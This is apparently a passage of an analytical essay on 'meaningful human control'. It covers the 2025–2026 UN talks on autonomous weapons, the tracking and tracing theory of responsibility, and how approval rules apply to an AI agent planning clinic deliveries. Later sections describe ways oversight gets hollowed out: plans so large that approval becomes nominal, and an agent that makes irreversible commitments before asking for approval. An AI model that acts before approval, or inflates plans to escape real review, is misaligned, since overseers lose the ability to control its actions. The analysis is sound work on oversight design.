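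The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* of 18 December 2025 records wording on which the group had reached provisional consensus. It accepts that humanitarian law places obligations on people and states, not machines, and that "context-appropriate human judgement and control" is needed to keep autonomous weapons within the law. It also lists measures that resemble many of the ICRC's proposals but are mostly weaker.

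| Subject | ICRC proposals | GGE on LAWS, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Unpredictable weapons | Ban weapons whose effects users can't sufficiently understand, predict and explain | Ban the use of weapons whose effects users can't anticipate and limit as the law requires |
| Targets | Ban weapons that target people; allow only objects that are military by nature | States should limit the types of target and restrict use to "military objects" |
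| Time, area and number of strikes | Mandatory limits | States should restrict the scale of the operation, which includes all three |
| Civilians | Use only where no civilians or civilian objects are present | States should keep weapons within a defined perimeter to reduce the likelihood of harm |
| Stopping the weapon | Supervision and timely intervention as far as feasible; otherwise self-destruction or neutralisation | States should ensure timely deactivation, a self-destruct or similar mechanism, or both |

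Most of the right-hand column lists things that states "should" do. In the last row, the ICRC accepts self-destruction as a substitute only when supervision and intervention aren't feasible, whereas the rolling text lets states choose it even when a person could have supervised the weapon.

The rolling text is more explicit than the ICRC's list in one respect. Under that text, states should ensure that a weapon can't significantly change its own mission parameters, including through learning while it runs, without human intervention. They should also give operators understandable interfaces and take steps against *automation bias*, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily.

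The December 2025 version of the definition no longer includes the clause on "nominal" human input that Article 36 supported in 2024. It covers systems that identify, select and engage a target without an operator intervening in those tasks, so a system whose operator merely presses a button before each strike could again fall outside the definition.

### The outcome in November 2026

Many states wanted to turn the group's work into a treaty. In September 2025 Brazil told the group, on behalf of 42 countries, that the rolling text was a sufficient basis for negotiations. A year later more than 70 states supported this position, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). In resolution 80/57, the UN General Assembly called on the convention's members to complete the elements "with a view to future negotiations".

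The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. The wording disappointed supporters of a treaty. Human Rights Watch judged in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) that the report didn't fully reflect the progress made but was enough to start negotiations. The South Korean magazine Hankyoreh 21 reported that phrases about human control and protection had been removed. The December 2025 text is therefore better evidence of what states were provisionally willing to accept than of what they finally adopted.

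The convention's review conference met in Geneva that November to decide what to do next. On 18 November, the ICRC warned states that they had to act at once to preserve meaningful human control over the use of force. The ICRC evidently still describes its goal with that phrase, though it doesn't need a treaty to include it.

Early on 21 November, the conference agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 but did not commit to binding rules (Associated Press, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, ABC News, 2026). Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, had proposed starting negotiations on rules. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the result a "significant achievement" but acknowledged that people could view it optimistically or pessimistically.

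*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the wording of the proposed mandate changed. Løvold writes for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, so the account isn't neutral. A clear majority at first backed a mandate to negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028. By about two o'clock on the last night, the proposal was to "negotiate" an instrument that included prohibitions and restrictions but might not be binding. Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions", and by 3:30 both phrases had been removed. Because the convention works by consensus, any member can block a binding agreement in 2028 as well.

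Three days later the ICRC's president, Mirjana Spoljaric (2026), told the UN Security Council that no weapon or technology should put the conduct of hostilities beyond human control.

### Why some states oppose binding rules

Russia and the United States have long argued at the UN talks that existing humanitarian law already covers autonomous weapons. Russia has added that states don't agree on what an autonomous weapon is, and that each state should decide for itself what form human control takes. The United States has argued that autonomy can make weapons more accurate and so spare civilians. Both countries also have military reasons, and an Associated Press report in ABC News described them as wanting more freedom to develop such weapons.

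The argument from existing law has some force, and the ICRC accepts part of it. It derives many of its proposed limits from current rules, and thinks a rigorous legal review of a new weapon should already impose many of them. But it says states disagree about which limits those rules imply. If two states promise to obey existing law, and only one thinks the law prohibits autonomous weapons in cities, civilians in a city can't know from those promises what to expect. A treaty would settle the question, and some states presumably don't want one partly for that reason.

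The claim about accuracy is harder to dismiss. The ICRC would restrict autonomous weapons to places without civilians, which could prevent a commander from using a precise autonomous weapon in a town where the only alternative was artillery that would kill more people. The ICRC reads the law as requiring commanders to choose the feasible weapon that does least harm to civilians, which in this case might be the autonomous one. In its 2026 answers on military AI, the ICRC replies that these technologies often increase the risks to civilians in practice. That is a reason to doubt general promises that they will reduce harm to civilians, but it doesn't show that the restriction would save lives in every case.

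Military competition is a further obstacle. The ICRC notes that some powers have kept anti-personnel mines because they don't want to give them up before their potential adversaries do. It thinks bans work best when they come before a weapon reaches the battlefield, as with blinding lasers, because nobody has to give up a weapon they already use. That opportunity may be closing for autonomous weapons. Activists cited by the Associated Press say armed drones that can strike targets independently have already appeared in a few conflicts, though they aren't yet widely used.

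## What do the tracking and tracing conditions require?

Article 36 and the ICRC based their standards mainly on the law of armed conflict. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, philosophers at Delft University of Technology, started from the more general question of when a person has the kind of control over their actions that makes it fair to hold them responsible. They complained that policymakers and designers had no detailed theory of meaningful human control, and so couldn't tell which laws or designs it required.

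One theory of meaningful human control has two conditions, tracking and tracing. *Tracking* requires a system's behaviour to respond to the relevant human reasons and facts, so that the behaviour would change if those reasons or facts were different. *Tracing* requires that at least one person who designs or uses the system both understands what it can do and recognises that others may rightly hold them responsible for what it does. Neither condition is specific to weapons. Researchers have also applied them to surgical robots, medical diagnosis and smart homes, according to *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* (Kozlovski, 2025).

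### Guidance control

Both conditions come from the debate about free will. *Incompatibilists* think nobody can be responsible for an action if causes such as genes, upbringing and brain chemistry fully explain it. Some conclude that people have a special power to escape those causes, and others that nobody is ever responsible for anything. *Compatibilists* think people can be responsible even for actions that such causes fully explain, as long as they have the right kind of control.

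Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven build on a compatibilist theory without trying to settle this debate. A compatibilist can judge responsibility by asking whether the process that led to an action was of the right kind, even if part of it ran on a computer. If responsibility instead depended on a special power that only humans have, handing a decision to a machine might by itself remove responsibility for it.

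The tracking and tracing conditions draw on a theory by John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who in 1998 called the right kind of control *guidance control*. A person has guidance control over an action if the mechanism that produced it responds to reasons and is the person's own. The mechanism is the process that led to the action, such as deliberating, following a habit or giving in to a craving.

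To respond to reasons, as Veluwenkamp (2022) summarises the theory, the mechanism must lead the person to recognise the relevant reasons in many circumstances, and to act on some reasons in at least some circumstances. Suppose someone with agoraphobia sees from a window that a person in the street needs help. They recognise that they ought to go out, but the phobia stops them from acting on that reason, so they lack guidance control.

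This test depends on what the mechanism would do in circumstances that didn't arise, even if the person couldn't have brought them about. Responsiveness to reasons is a property of the mechanism that actually operated, just as fragility is a property of a glass that never leaves a locked cabinet.

The requirement that the mechanism be the person's own deals with cases such as brainwashing. A brainwashed person may respond to reasons very well, but the reasons are somebody else's. For Fischer and Ravizza, people make a mechanism their own by taking responsibility for it. This means seeing that their decisions affect the world and that others may praise or blame them for those effects, and having good evidence for both beliefs. Someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin knows that the method is random, so they can't use the coin toss as an excuse for the result.

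Fischer and Ravizza wrote mainly about what happens in one person's mind. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat an autonomous system as part of the mechanism through which people act, so they judge the whole arrangement, including the machine, its human operators and the interfaces they use. In the clinic example, the coordinator would be part of the mechanism, and a coordinator who had no time to read a plan would be a defect in it.

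### Nozick and the tennis match

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven borrow from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge to make "responds to reasons" more precise. They explain the idea with a tennis example.

You are watching a Wimbledon final in which Federer is about to beat Nadal. While you make coffee, rain stops play and the broadcaster switches to a recording of last year's final, which Federer also won against Nadal. You come back, see Federer serving for the match, and turn the television off, sure that he is this year's champion. Play then resumes and Federer wins. Your belief is true and you have good grounds for it, but you don't know that Federer won.

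Nozick can explain why. On his theory, a person *S* knows that something, *P*, is the case if:

1. *P* is true.
2. *S* believes that *P*.
3. If *P* were not true, *S* would not believe that *P*.
4. If *P* were true, *S* would believe that *P*.

Your belief about Federer fails the third condition because, if he had lost after the rain, you would still have believed that he had won. The fourth condition goes beyond the first two because it also covers other situations in which *P* is true. Nozick said that a belief meeting these conditions *tracks* the truth, as the mercury in a thermometer tracks the temperature.

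The same questions apply to a machine that supplies beliefs to people. Suppose a commander relies on a sensor system to find out whether there are children in a building. To track this, the system would have to report children if there were any and report none if there weren't. A system that always reported "no children" wouldn't track whether children were present, even though it would be right about every building without them.

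### Tracking facts and tracking reasons

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require a system to track the morally relevant facts, so that the people who rely on it get accurate information. It must also track the relevant human reasons and act on them, so that its behaviour changes when the reasons do. They want people to be able to demonstrate and verify this responsiveness, however many layers of software separate a person from the final effect.

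A system can succeed in one direction and fail in the other. If a weapon's cameras reliably detect children but nobody can alter its target list after launch, it tracks the children's arrival but not the commander's reason to call off the strike. Another weapon might obey every order immediately but mistake schools for barracks, and so fail to track the commander's reason for ordering the strike, which was to hit barracks.

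Their main illustration is a program trained to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies. It sorts new pictures without a mistake, but it does so by detecting snow, because most of the wolves in its training pictures stood in snow and the huskies didn't.

| Picture | Answer from a program that looks for snow | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Wolf in snow | Wolf | Wolf |
| Husky on grass | Husky | Husky |
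| Husky in snow | Wolf | Husky |
| Wolf on grass | Husky | Wolf |

The program makes no mistakes on new pictures that resemble the first two rows. To track wolves, however, it would also have to meet two conditions across a wide variety of backgrounds: if the animal were not a wolf, the program would not answer "wolf", and if it were a wolf, it would. The program fails the first condition by answering "wolf" for a husky in snow, and the second by not answering "wolf" for a wolf on grass.

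A good record therefore doesn't establish tracking. The tester has to think of situations that separate the right property from the features that usually occur with it, and then test the system in them. That is easy with dogs and snow, but much harder when nobody knows which accidental pattern a system has learned.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that a system that works with probabilities can meet the tracking condition, but they say someone has to set a reasonable threshold for how reliable it must be for a given purpose. They give no number, and they expect the threshold to vary. For example, a robot in a hospital should probably respond more to signs of distress than a robot in a shop.

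They also let designers improve tracking by changing the surroundings. A self-driving car that can't deal safely with cyclists might still be under meaningful human control if it has a lane that cyclists never enter. The ICRC's barriers for keeping civilians away from a weapon work similarly.

Whether a system tracks something also depends on the people in it. Suppose a cockpit fuel gauge always shows 10% more fuel than there is. A crew that knows about the error can still use the gauge to track the fuel level, but a new crew that hasn't been told about it can't. The gauge is the same in both cases, so we can't find out whether a system tracks something by testing the machine alone.

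### Whose reasons count?

The tracking condition requires a system to respond to human reasons, but these can belong to designers, programmers, legislators or policymakers rather than the operator. A self-driving car that stops at a red light against its passenger's wishes still tracks the reasons behind the traffic laws. The machine has to respond only to the reasons that matter for its job, so it doesn't need a general capacity for moral understanding.

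Suppose a commander knows that an autonomous weapon can't comply with the laws of war, and uses it in an unlawful attack to gain a military advantage. The weapon doesn't respond to many things that ought to matter, but it does respond to the commander's reasons and to the battlefield features the commander wants it to respond to. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept the uncomfortable conclusion that the weapon meets both conditions, and they consider the commander plainly guilty. On their account, meaningful human control is necessary for a system to be morally good, but not sufficient.

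The verdict makes sense if the theory is meant to establish whether someone is responsible, since it would be odd if a commander could escape blame by choosing a crude weapon. It fits less well with the definition, which refers to the moral reasons *relevant in the circumstances*, because the lives of civilians in the target area seem to be among the most relevant reasons.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven acknowledge that deciding which reasons are relevant is a moral choice, and that two people could accept the tracking condition and still disagree about whether a particular system meets it. Almost every machine responds to somebody's reasons, so a designer who can freely choose whose reasons count will rarely fail to meet the condition.

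### Tracing

Sometimes nobody seems to meet the conditions for responsibility at the moment harm occurs. A very drunk driver, for example, may be unable to control the car when it crashes. We still blame the driver because they chose to drink knowing that they would drive, and philosophers say that the responsibility *traces* back to that choice. Tracing can also clear the driver if someone else secretly drugged their tea, because the responsibility then traces back to that person.

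A drunk driver makes both choices alone, but many people contribute to what an autonomous system does. Van den Hoven had earlier discussed pilots of aircraft with collision-avoidance systems. In a split-second emergency, the pilot normally lets the system steer but can override it. Before flying, pilots should check that the cockpit will let them do what they ought to, or have someone else check. A pilot who could have done this but didn't may be responsible for a later collision, even if by then the system left the pilot no way to prevent it.

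But no pilot can inspect everything, so pilots rely on engineers, inspectors and mechanics. If one of them failed, responsibility may trace to that person instead. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven infer that designers also have a duty not to make it impossible or unduly difficult for users to check whether the system allows them to meet their obligations.

The tracing condition combines this idea with Fischer and Ravizza's requirement that a mechanism be the person's own. Among the people who design, program, operate or deploy the system, there must be at least one who:

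- (a) understands, or is in a position to understand, what the system can do and how its use could affect the world; and
- (b) understands, or is in a position to understand, that others may have legitimate moral reactions to them because of those effects and their own role.

The same person has to meet both clauses. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a weapon whose programmers are well aware of its limits but don't feel responsible for how anyone uses it, because they assume that commanders will make the morally important decisions. The commanders accept that these decisions are theirs, but they have had too little training and overestimate the weapon. Nobody intends any misuse, but no one person has both the necessary knowledge and the sense of responsibility. If the weapon then kills civilians, there is arguably a responsibility gap.

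The case also shows why tracing is supposed to help prevent accidents as well as identify who is to blame for them. Someone who knows a weapon's limits and expects to answer for its effects has both the ability and the motive to prevent harm. In the example, the programmers have the ability and the commanders have the motive, but neither group has both.

Neither clause is very precise. Kozlovski asks whether "understanding" a system means knowing how it typically behaves or having expert knowledge of its internal logic, and says the theory deliberately leaves this open so that people can adapt it to different settings. The theory does rule out choosing a responsible person arbitrarily. In 2018 an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, while a test driver was on board. According to Kozlovski, just designating the test driver as responsible would not satisfy tracing, because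 the responsible person would need suitable training and a real ability to act.

Under a literal reading of "in a position to understand", a system can pass because its operator could have read the manual, even if the operator never did. Yet Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also say that a system may be outside meaningful human control if its commanders don't feel that its actions are their own, however strict their legal duties are. This stricter reading seems closer to the condition's purpose, since a person who could have understood a danger but didn't won't act on it.

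Tracking and tracing are both necessary conditions. A system that fails either one isn't under meaningful human control, however well it performs. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven don't claim that the two together are sufficient, so a system that meets both might still not be under meaningful human control.

### Must someone decide just before each attack?

Scholars disagree, as Article 36 and the ICRC do, about how close to each attack a person has to decide. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven report that Peter Asaro and Mary O'Connell insist on a "near-time decision". On this view, a human operator must decide to start each attack, and must do so shortly before it happens.

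A military planner might reply that the important decisions come earlier. Roorda (2015) argued in *NATO's targeting process* that the machine itself doesn't have to be able to distinguish civilians from combatants or judge whether harm to civilians would be excessive. If commanders follow the targeting procedures properly, they will use an autonomous weapon only where it will behave as they intend. If they use it anywhere else, responsibility traces to their culpable decision. On this argument, people remain in control in both cases and there is no responsibility gap.

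Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree with Roorda that a controller needn't be close to the effect in time or space. Neither of their conditions includes a deadline. They also agree that rules and official roles help make people responsible, since commanders are answerable for an attack partly because they hold that position.

They reject the assumption that existing procedures will be enough for any future weapon. A procedure can require a commander to understand a weapon without bringing that understanding about. They cite Dan Saxon, a former war crimes prosecutor, who listed what a general would have to consider before using an autonomous weapon:

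- its range, accuracy and explosive power compared with weapons that people operate, and whether civilians may be present
- whether it can comply with humanitarian law in that particular place
- whether the mission calls for closer human supervision than usual
- whether the general's staff could switch it off immediately
- whether the enemy could tamper with its software or take it over
- how well trained its operators are

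A busy general may not manage all this, so clause (a) may not be met. Clause (b) may not be met either, because people who rely on computers for decisions may come to feel less responsible for the results.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agreed with the critics about the robots that existed in 2018. They thought these machines couldn't follow the reasoning that humanitarian law requires or adjust to the confusion of a real battlefield. A weapon that started attacks there without supervision would fail the tracking condition, even if its commander had completed all the required paperwork.

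On this account, a near-time decision is one way of meeting the conditions, and whether anything else could replace it depends on the weapon, the place and the people. It also follows that a near-time decision might achieve nothing. Horowitz and Scharre's button-presser, for example, decides very close to each attack but adds no understanding of it.

Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) criticise the Dutch position that commanders exercise control at the planning stage. They argue that control at this stage is little help in *dynamic targeting*, where forces pursue targets that appear unexpectedly, and that this is especially worrying when civilians are present. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven could accept this objection, because if a target appears after planning is over, the planners had no reasons concerning it for the weapon to follow. Amoroso and Tamburrini also think that imposing one procedure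 on every weapon and use would be too restrictive.

### Proximal and distal reasons

People usually have several reasons for a single action. Giulio Mecacci and Santoni de Sio give the example of a driver who steers right to leave the motorway, but also to go home, get to bed early, and do well at work the next day. As Veluwenkamp explains, they arrange such reasons on a *proximity scale*. *Proximal reasons*, such as the intention to steer right, tend to be simple and close in time to the action. *Distal reasons*, such as the plan to get home safely, are more remote and complex, and a single one can shape many actions. Values and laws are even more distal, and they often belong to people who aren't in the car.

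Mecacci and Santoni de Sio developed the scale for *dual-mode* cars, which can drive themselves some of the time but rely on a person to take over when necessary. In 2016 a driver died when a car in autonomous mode mistook a large white truck for part of the sky. In one sense the driver had control the whole time, since the car responded well to proximal reasons and would have slowed down if the driver had braked.

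But the driver also wanted to arrive alive, and the car did not respond to that. It didn't detect the truck, and it couldn't recognise that the driver wasn't ready to step in. A better design might have slowed the car gradually and stopped it at the roadside after the driver ignored several warnings.

Mecacci and Santoni de Sio conclude that more automation can mean more human control. The car that stops by itself leaves the driver less to do, but its behavior matches the driver's wishes more closely. Counting how often a person intervenes would also be the wrong way to measure control.

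They sketch a simple rule for when reasons conflict. The car acts on the most proximal reason available unless it conflicts with a more distal one. In Kozlovski's account of their example, a person is manually driving towards an obstacle, and the car takes over to avoid a collision because safety is the more distal reason.

The rule works only if the most distal reasons deserve priority. A driver's plan to reach work by nine is more distal than the intention to brake for a child. The rule puts braking first only because a norm against running people over is more distal still. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio offer the rule as one possible policy and say that a different one might give drivers more freedom.

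### Good reasons and actual reasons

The proximity scale consists largely of intentions, plans and goals. Veluwenkamp objects that these aren't the kind of reasons a system should track. A *motivating reason* is the reason for which somebody acts, which philosophers often understand as a belief combined with a desire. A *normative reason* is a fact that counts in favour of an action. If I take an umbrella because I wrongly believe it will rain, I have a motivating reason to take it but no normative reason.

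This distinction is independent of the one between proximal and distal reasons. A driver can be wrong about a proximal reason, such as whether turning right leads off the motorway, or about a distal one, such as whether an early night will help their career.

Veluwenkamp argues that tracking must concern normative reasons, because the theory of guidance control concerns them. For example, a drug addict with an irresistible craving wants a high, believes the drug will provide one, and takes it. The addict's behaviour responds perfectly to their motivating reasons, but they can't respond to the good reasons to stop. If responding to motivating reasons were enough for control, the addict would have control, and the theory would fail in one of the cases it was meant to explain.

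If Veluwenkamp is right, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven may have to change their verdict on the unlawful attack. The weapon follows the commander's motivating reasons but responds to none of the strong normative reasons against the attack. It would then seem to fail the tracking condition, even though the commander is obviously to blame.

Kozlovski raises a practical objection to cars that track only normative reasons. Such a car would refuse to run over a neighbour's flower bed for revenge, which seems sensible. It would also refuse to drive a gambling addict to a casino to gamble away their child's college fund. That decision is terrible, but it isn't obvious that a car should be able to veto it. People are entitled to make some bad decisions, and a system that always did what was best would leave them less control over their own lives.

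### Reasons that belong to nobody in particular

Veluwenkamp's proposal has a further problem, which Veluwenkamp points out. Some reasons are *agent-relative*, meaning they depend on who you are. If I should visit a woman in hospital because she is *my* mother, you don't share that reason. Other reasons are *agent-neutral*. If I should drive carefully because it prevents accidents, so should anyone else in my circumstances. Classical utilitarianism, which tells everyone to produce as much happiness as possible, makes all moral reasons agent-neutral.

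Now suppose a self-driving car injures someone, and we want to know who is responsible. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio suggest that it helps to identify whose reasons the car was tracking. Veluwenkamp argues as follows:

1. A theory of meaningful human control should tell us who is responsible when a system causes harm.
2. According to its supporters, the tracking condition plays an important part in this.
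3. If all reasons are agent-neutral, the tracking condition can't play that part, because the operator's reasons are also the designer's reasons and everyone else's.

So the theory, as its supporters present it, is incompatible with the view that all reasons are agent-neutral. This matters because many versions of consequentialism imply that view.

Veluwenkamp describes three ways supporters could respond. They could deny that all reasons are agent-neutral, which would mean rejecting several major moral theories. They could return to motivating reasons, which always belong to someone because they are states of that person's mind, but then they couldn't appeal to the theory of guidance control. Or they could stop using tracking to assign responsibility and use only tracing, which is the option Veluwenkamp prefers.

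The third option has fewer drawbacks than it might seem to. In the story of the programmers and the commanders, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven find a responsibility gap by looking only at who understood what, not at whose reasons the weapon followed. The change would also distinguish the conditions more clearly, since tracking would concern whether the system behaves as it should, and tracing whether anyone can answer for it. The unlawful attack would no longer pose a difficulty, because a weapon could fail to track good reasons while responsibility still traced to the commander.

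Even good reasons may not determine what a system should do. Kozlovski borrows an example from the philosopher Joseph Raz, in which someone must choose between careers as a lawyer and a clarinettist. Neither career need be better, but they aren't equal in the way two identical banknotes are. A system that identified every relevant reason and weighed each properly could still face such a choice, and the reasons it tracked wouldn't explain which option it picked. Kozlovski argues that neither Veluwenkamp's proposal nor the proximity scale solves this problem, and leaves the solution to later work.

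### Does the phrase have too many meanings?

Scott Robbins, who writes on the ethics of AI, thinks people use "meaningful human control" as though its meaning were obvious. According to *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025), Robbins examines each of the three words separately. "Meaningful" could describe the control, or the person who has it, such as a radiologist rather than a passer-by. It could also refer to the parts of life that people want to keep deciding for themselves. The "human" might be a designer, an operator, a government or someone the system affects. The "control" might be over the training data, the inputs, the outputs or the decision to use AI at all.

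Robbins worries that a company will secure one kind of meaningful human control and overlook the rest. For example, it might give an operator a stop button but leave job applicants with no idea how to present themselves to the software that assesses them. Robbins doesn't propose to abandon the phrase or settle on one true meaning.

Robbins considers the tracking condition a narrow interpretation, in which control is "human" because the machine responds to reasons as a human would. A system could then satisfy the tracking condition without any person taking part in a particular decision. This is true of tracking, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven intended it. But they also require tracing, which no machine can satisfy by itself, even if it behaves as a human would.

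Article 36's defence of the word "meaningful" is also a partial reply to Robbins, because the group never meant "meaningful human control" to be a finished definition. Roff and Moyes even leave open how far away the human may be in time or distance. Liu and Xu add that the phrase gives supporters and critics of autonomous technology a common position.

The tracking and tracing conditions are more definite than the phrase "meaningful human control", but they still require judgement. Before testing a system against them, someone must decide whose reasons the system should follow, how reliably it should follow them, and how well the responsible person must understand the system.

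## Can a doctrine about attacks be applied to plans?

The tracking and tracing conditions could apply to any machine, but Article 36 and the ICRC designed their tests for attacks, so we need to check whether those tests make sense for a coordinator who approves delivery plans. Even for weapons, Roff and Moyes listed "Meaningful human control over what?" among the questions for states to negotiate, and asked whether the phrase applied to the technology itself or to the wider situation. Article 36's answer was "individual attacks". The nearest equivalent in a medical supply office is a plan.

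### How a plan differs from an attack

The law requires an attack to have a specific military objective, which sets at least a rough limit on what counts as one attack. No outside rule sets such a limit for a plan, so the developer of the clinic orchestrator could configure it to put one delivery in a plan or a month of deliveries.

Nobody can undo a strike, but a coordinator can undo some of the actions in a delivery plan. The coordinator can cancel most orders before the wholesaler ships them and can turn a van round, but can't rescue vaccines that have spoiled in a hot van. If 6 of the 40 actions in a plan are irreversible, and the coordinator spends the whole three minutes on those six, each gets 30 seconds instead of 4.5. A commander who had to approve 40 strikes couldn't save time this way, because all 40 would be irreversible. The coordinator can do so only if the plan shows which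 six actions are irreversible. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners decide what AI assistants may do, recommends that tools make the reversibility of actions clearer.

Humanitarian law also gives a commander a list of questions, such as whether the expected harm is excessive. Most office work has no such list. One coordinator might check a plan for cost and another for fairness between clinics, and both would record the same approval. In civilian law, Article 14 of the EU's AI Act makes human oversight a central safeguard for high-risk systems, according to *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026). But a general duty of oversight doesn't specify what makes a delivery plan acceptable.

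Because of these differences, part of the original argument does not apply to delivery plans. Article 36 reasoned that humanitarian law requires a person to judge each attack, but no treaty requires this for each box of dressings. The ICRC argued in its 2018 ethics report that people must take part in decisions to kill, injure and destroy, in peacetime as well as in war, but a delivery plan contains few such decisions.

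The practical reasons for human control apply better to plans. In Grounded Curiosity's *Operationalising human control*, the ICRC legal adviser Emily Defina argued that armed forces need human control for operational reasons as well as legal and ethical ones, because people can make sense of unfamiliar situations and overall goals. The same is true of a coordinator who knows that a clinic will be busy next week. Article 36's points about information going out of date and people pressing buttons without understanding don't depend on weapons either.

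### The case for applying it anyway

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven wanted to extend meaningful human control to every activity that puts basic rights at stake, including the rights to life, physical integrity, freedom and privacy. They pointed out that transport accidents, healthcare and the abuse of personal data can affect people's lives as much as military operations do. Their extension would clearly cover a clinic running out of insulin.

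They expected the content of the standard to change from one field to another. A self-driving car has to obey traffic rules, but it could be under meaningful human control even if it were unable to follow the laws of armed conflict. *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* took this further by translating the philosophy into methods from behavioural science and traffic engineering. On this approach, the questions about control carry over between fields, but the relevant reasons and rules depend on the field.

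Politicians have started to use the language of control for AI in general. In a House of Lords debate in January 2026, the Liberal Democrat peer Earl Russell asked what mechanisms the government was setting up to maintain "meaningful human control" (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). On 30 November 2026, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that "humans must always retain control over AI systems" (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). The first of his four proposed guardrails is that AI does what people want, and that people can tell when it is going wrong and step in. This is close to Article 36's demand for timely intervention. But Burnham's main worry was AI that improves itself without human direction, and he doesn't explain in the statement how much control is enough.

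Companies face the same question. More than 100 people, including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, contributed to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). Its companion report on AI agents calls putting meaningful human control into practice a central governance challenge as agents become more autonomous. If people are going to demand such control over software, it makes sense to try the tests the weapons debate has already produced.

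### How a larger plan can keep the rule and empty it

Article 36's central rule is that a machine may not move from one attack to the next without a new human judgement. If we replace "attack" with "plan", the clinic system complies. It also complies, at least formally, with the related rule that a machine may not set its own objectives without human authorisation, since a person chose the goal and the coordinator authorises every plan.

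Now suppose the developer wants fewer interruptions and lets each plan grow from 40 actions to 400. The week's work stays at 1,200 actions (assuming no action appears in two plans). The working day lasts eight hours, and the coordinator still spends three minutes on each plan.

| Actions in each plan | 40 | 400 | 1,200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approvals per week | 30 | 3 | 1 |
| Reading time per week | 90 minutes | 9 minutes | 3 minutes |
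| Reading time per action | 4.5 seconds | 0.45 seconds | 0.15 seconds |
| Working time each plan covers | 1 hour 20 minutes | 13 hours 20 minutes | 40 hours |
| Does a person approve every plan? | Yes | Yes | Yes |

With 400 actions in a plan, the coordinator makes three decisions a week and has less than half a second for each action. Article 36 feared that commanders would similarly group many actions under one decision by calling a whole campaign one attack. Commanders would have to defend that description to lawyers, but the clinic's developer can group actions this way just by changing a setting.

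Reading each plan for half an hour would restore the original 4.5 seconds per action, but it wouldn't help the coordinator predict on Monday morning what the clinics will need on Tuesday afternoon.

A longer plan also has to handle delays that would previously have triggered a new plan. The developer might add fallback instructions, such as "if the wholesaler ships late, send the second van first". Ten fallbacks, each either used or not, allow 2¹⁰ = 1,024 versions of the plan. The ICRC expects someone who activates a weapon to assess every strike it might make, and by the same test the coordinator would have to be satisfied with all 1,024 versions. Ten separate checks would be enough only if the fallbacks never affected one another. Two fallbacks might need the same van, so the coordinator would also have to consider 45 pairs, and then larger combinations. The clinic system has none of the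 ICRC's limits to keep this task manageable.

People have reasons to let plans grow. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus* cites Anthropic's finding, in the documentation for its Claude Mythos Preview model, that greater autonomy makes casual oversight harder and gives users a natural incentive to provide less oversight.

Approving one action at a time wouldn't solve the problem, because the coordinator would make 1,200 decisions a week without seeing how they fit together. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a review of research on AI agents, says that someone who approves a high-level plan can't catch an error in a low-level instruction, while someone who sees every action may miss the one that matters among hundreds. A sensible unit of approval is therefore one whose consequences a person can foresee, which is roughly how Article 36 would judge the size of an attack.

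### Between one approval and the next

With six plans in an eight-hour day, the coordinator approves one every 80 minutes on average. But the clinic system replans only when a delivery is delayed, and delays are irregular. When there are fewer delays, each approval covers a longer period, and on a day without any, the plan the coordinator approved at nine may still be running at five.

Some of the facts a plan relies on go out of date sooner than others. A clinic's stock may change by this afternoon, but its address won't. Suppose a clinic's refrigerator fails at ten and a van carrying vaccines is due at two. The van is on time, so nothing triggers a new plan, and the vaccines arrive at a clinic that can't keep them cold. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* proposes testing long-running agents on such problems, including out-of-date observations and tasks that an agent should cancel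 instead of completing.

When a delay does trigger a new plan, the old one is already under way. Vans sit idle if the system pauses while the coordinator reads the new plan, but if it carries on, the situation the plan describes keeps changing. The designer also has to decide what a rejection does, because refusing the new plan doesn't necessarily stop the old one or rule out similar plans later. *Let the Agent Do It?* recommends letting users distinguish between denying a single action and ruling out a whole approach. Without that distinction, a coordinator who rejects a plan for skipping one rural clinic may get another plan that skips a different one.

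A system might also act before requesting approval. If the orchestrator hires a refrigerated van on non-refundable terms and then submits a plan that uses it, the coordinator can no longer make the original choice. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* describes a request made after an irreversible action as notification, not control.

The clinic coordinator can stop the whole system at any time, which seems to satisfy Article 36's demand for a potential to intervene. But the coordinator may not know there is a reason to stop, because the services report to the orchestrator. Calling off an attack usually spares the people nearby, whereas switching off a supply system could leave 60 clinics without medicine. The coordinator therefore needs a safe way to stop, perhaps by blocking new orders while letting loaded vans finish their rounds.

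People who work with agents already do much of their supervising outside the approval step. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) found that software developers set limits beforehand, planned with the agent, monitored its work, and reviewed the results. Approving a plan is part of the shared planning, and someone still has to do the other three tasks. The Singapore report also cites Anthropic's data on how people use its agents, in which experienced users let agents proceed automatically more often but also interrupted them more often. These users seem to have shifted some of their control from approving work in advance to interrupting it once it is under way. A coordinator with other work may not be watching closely enough to do the same.

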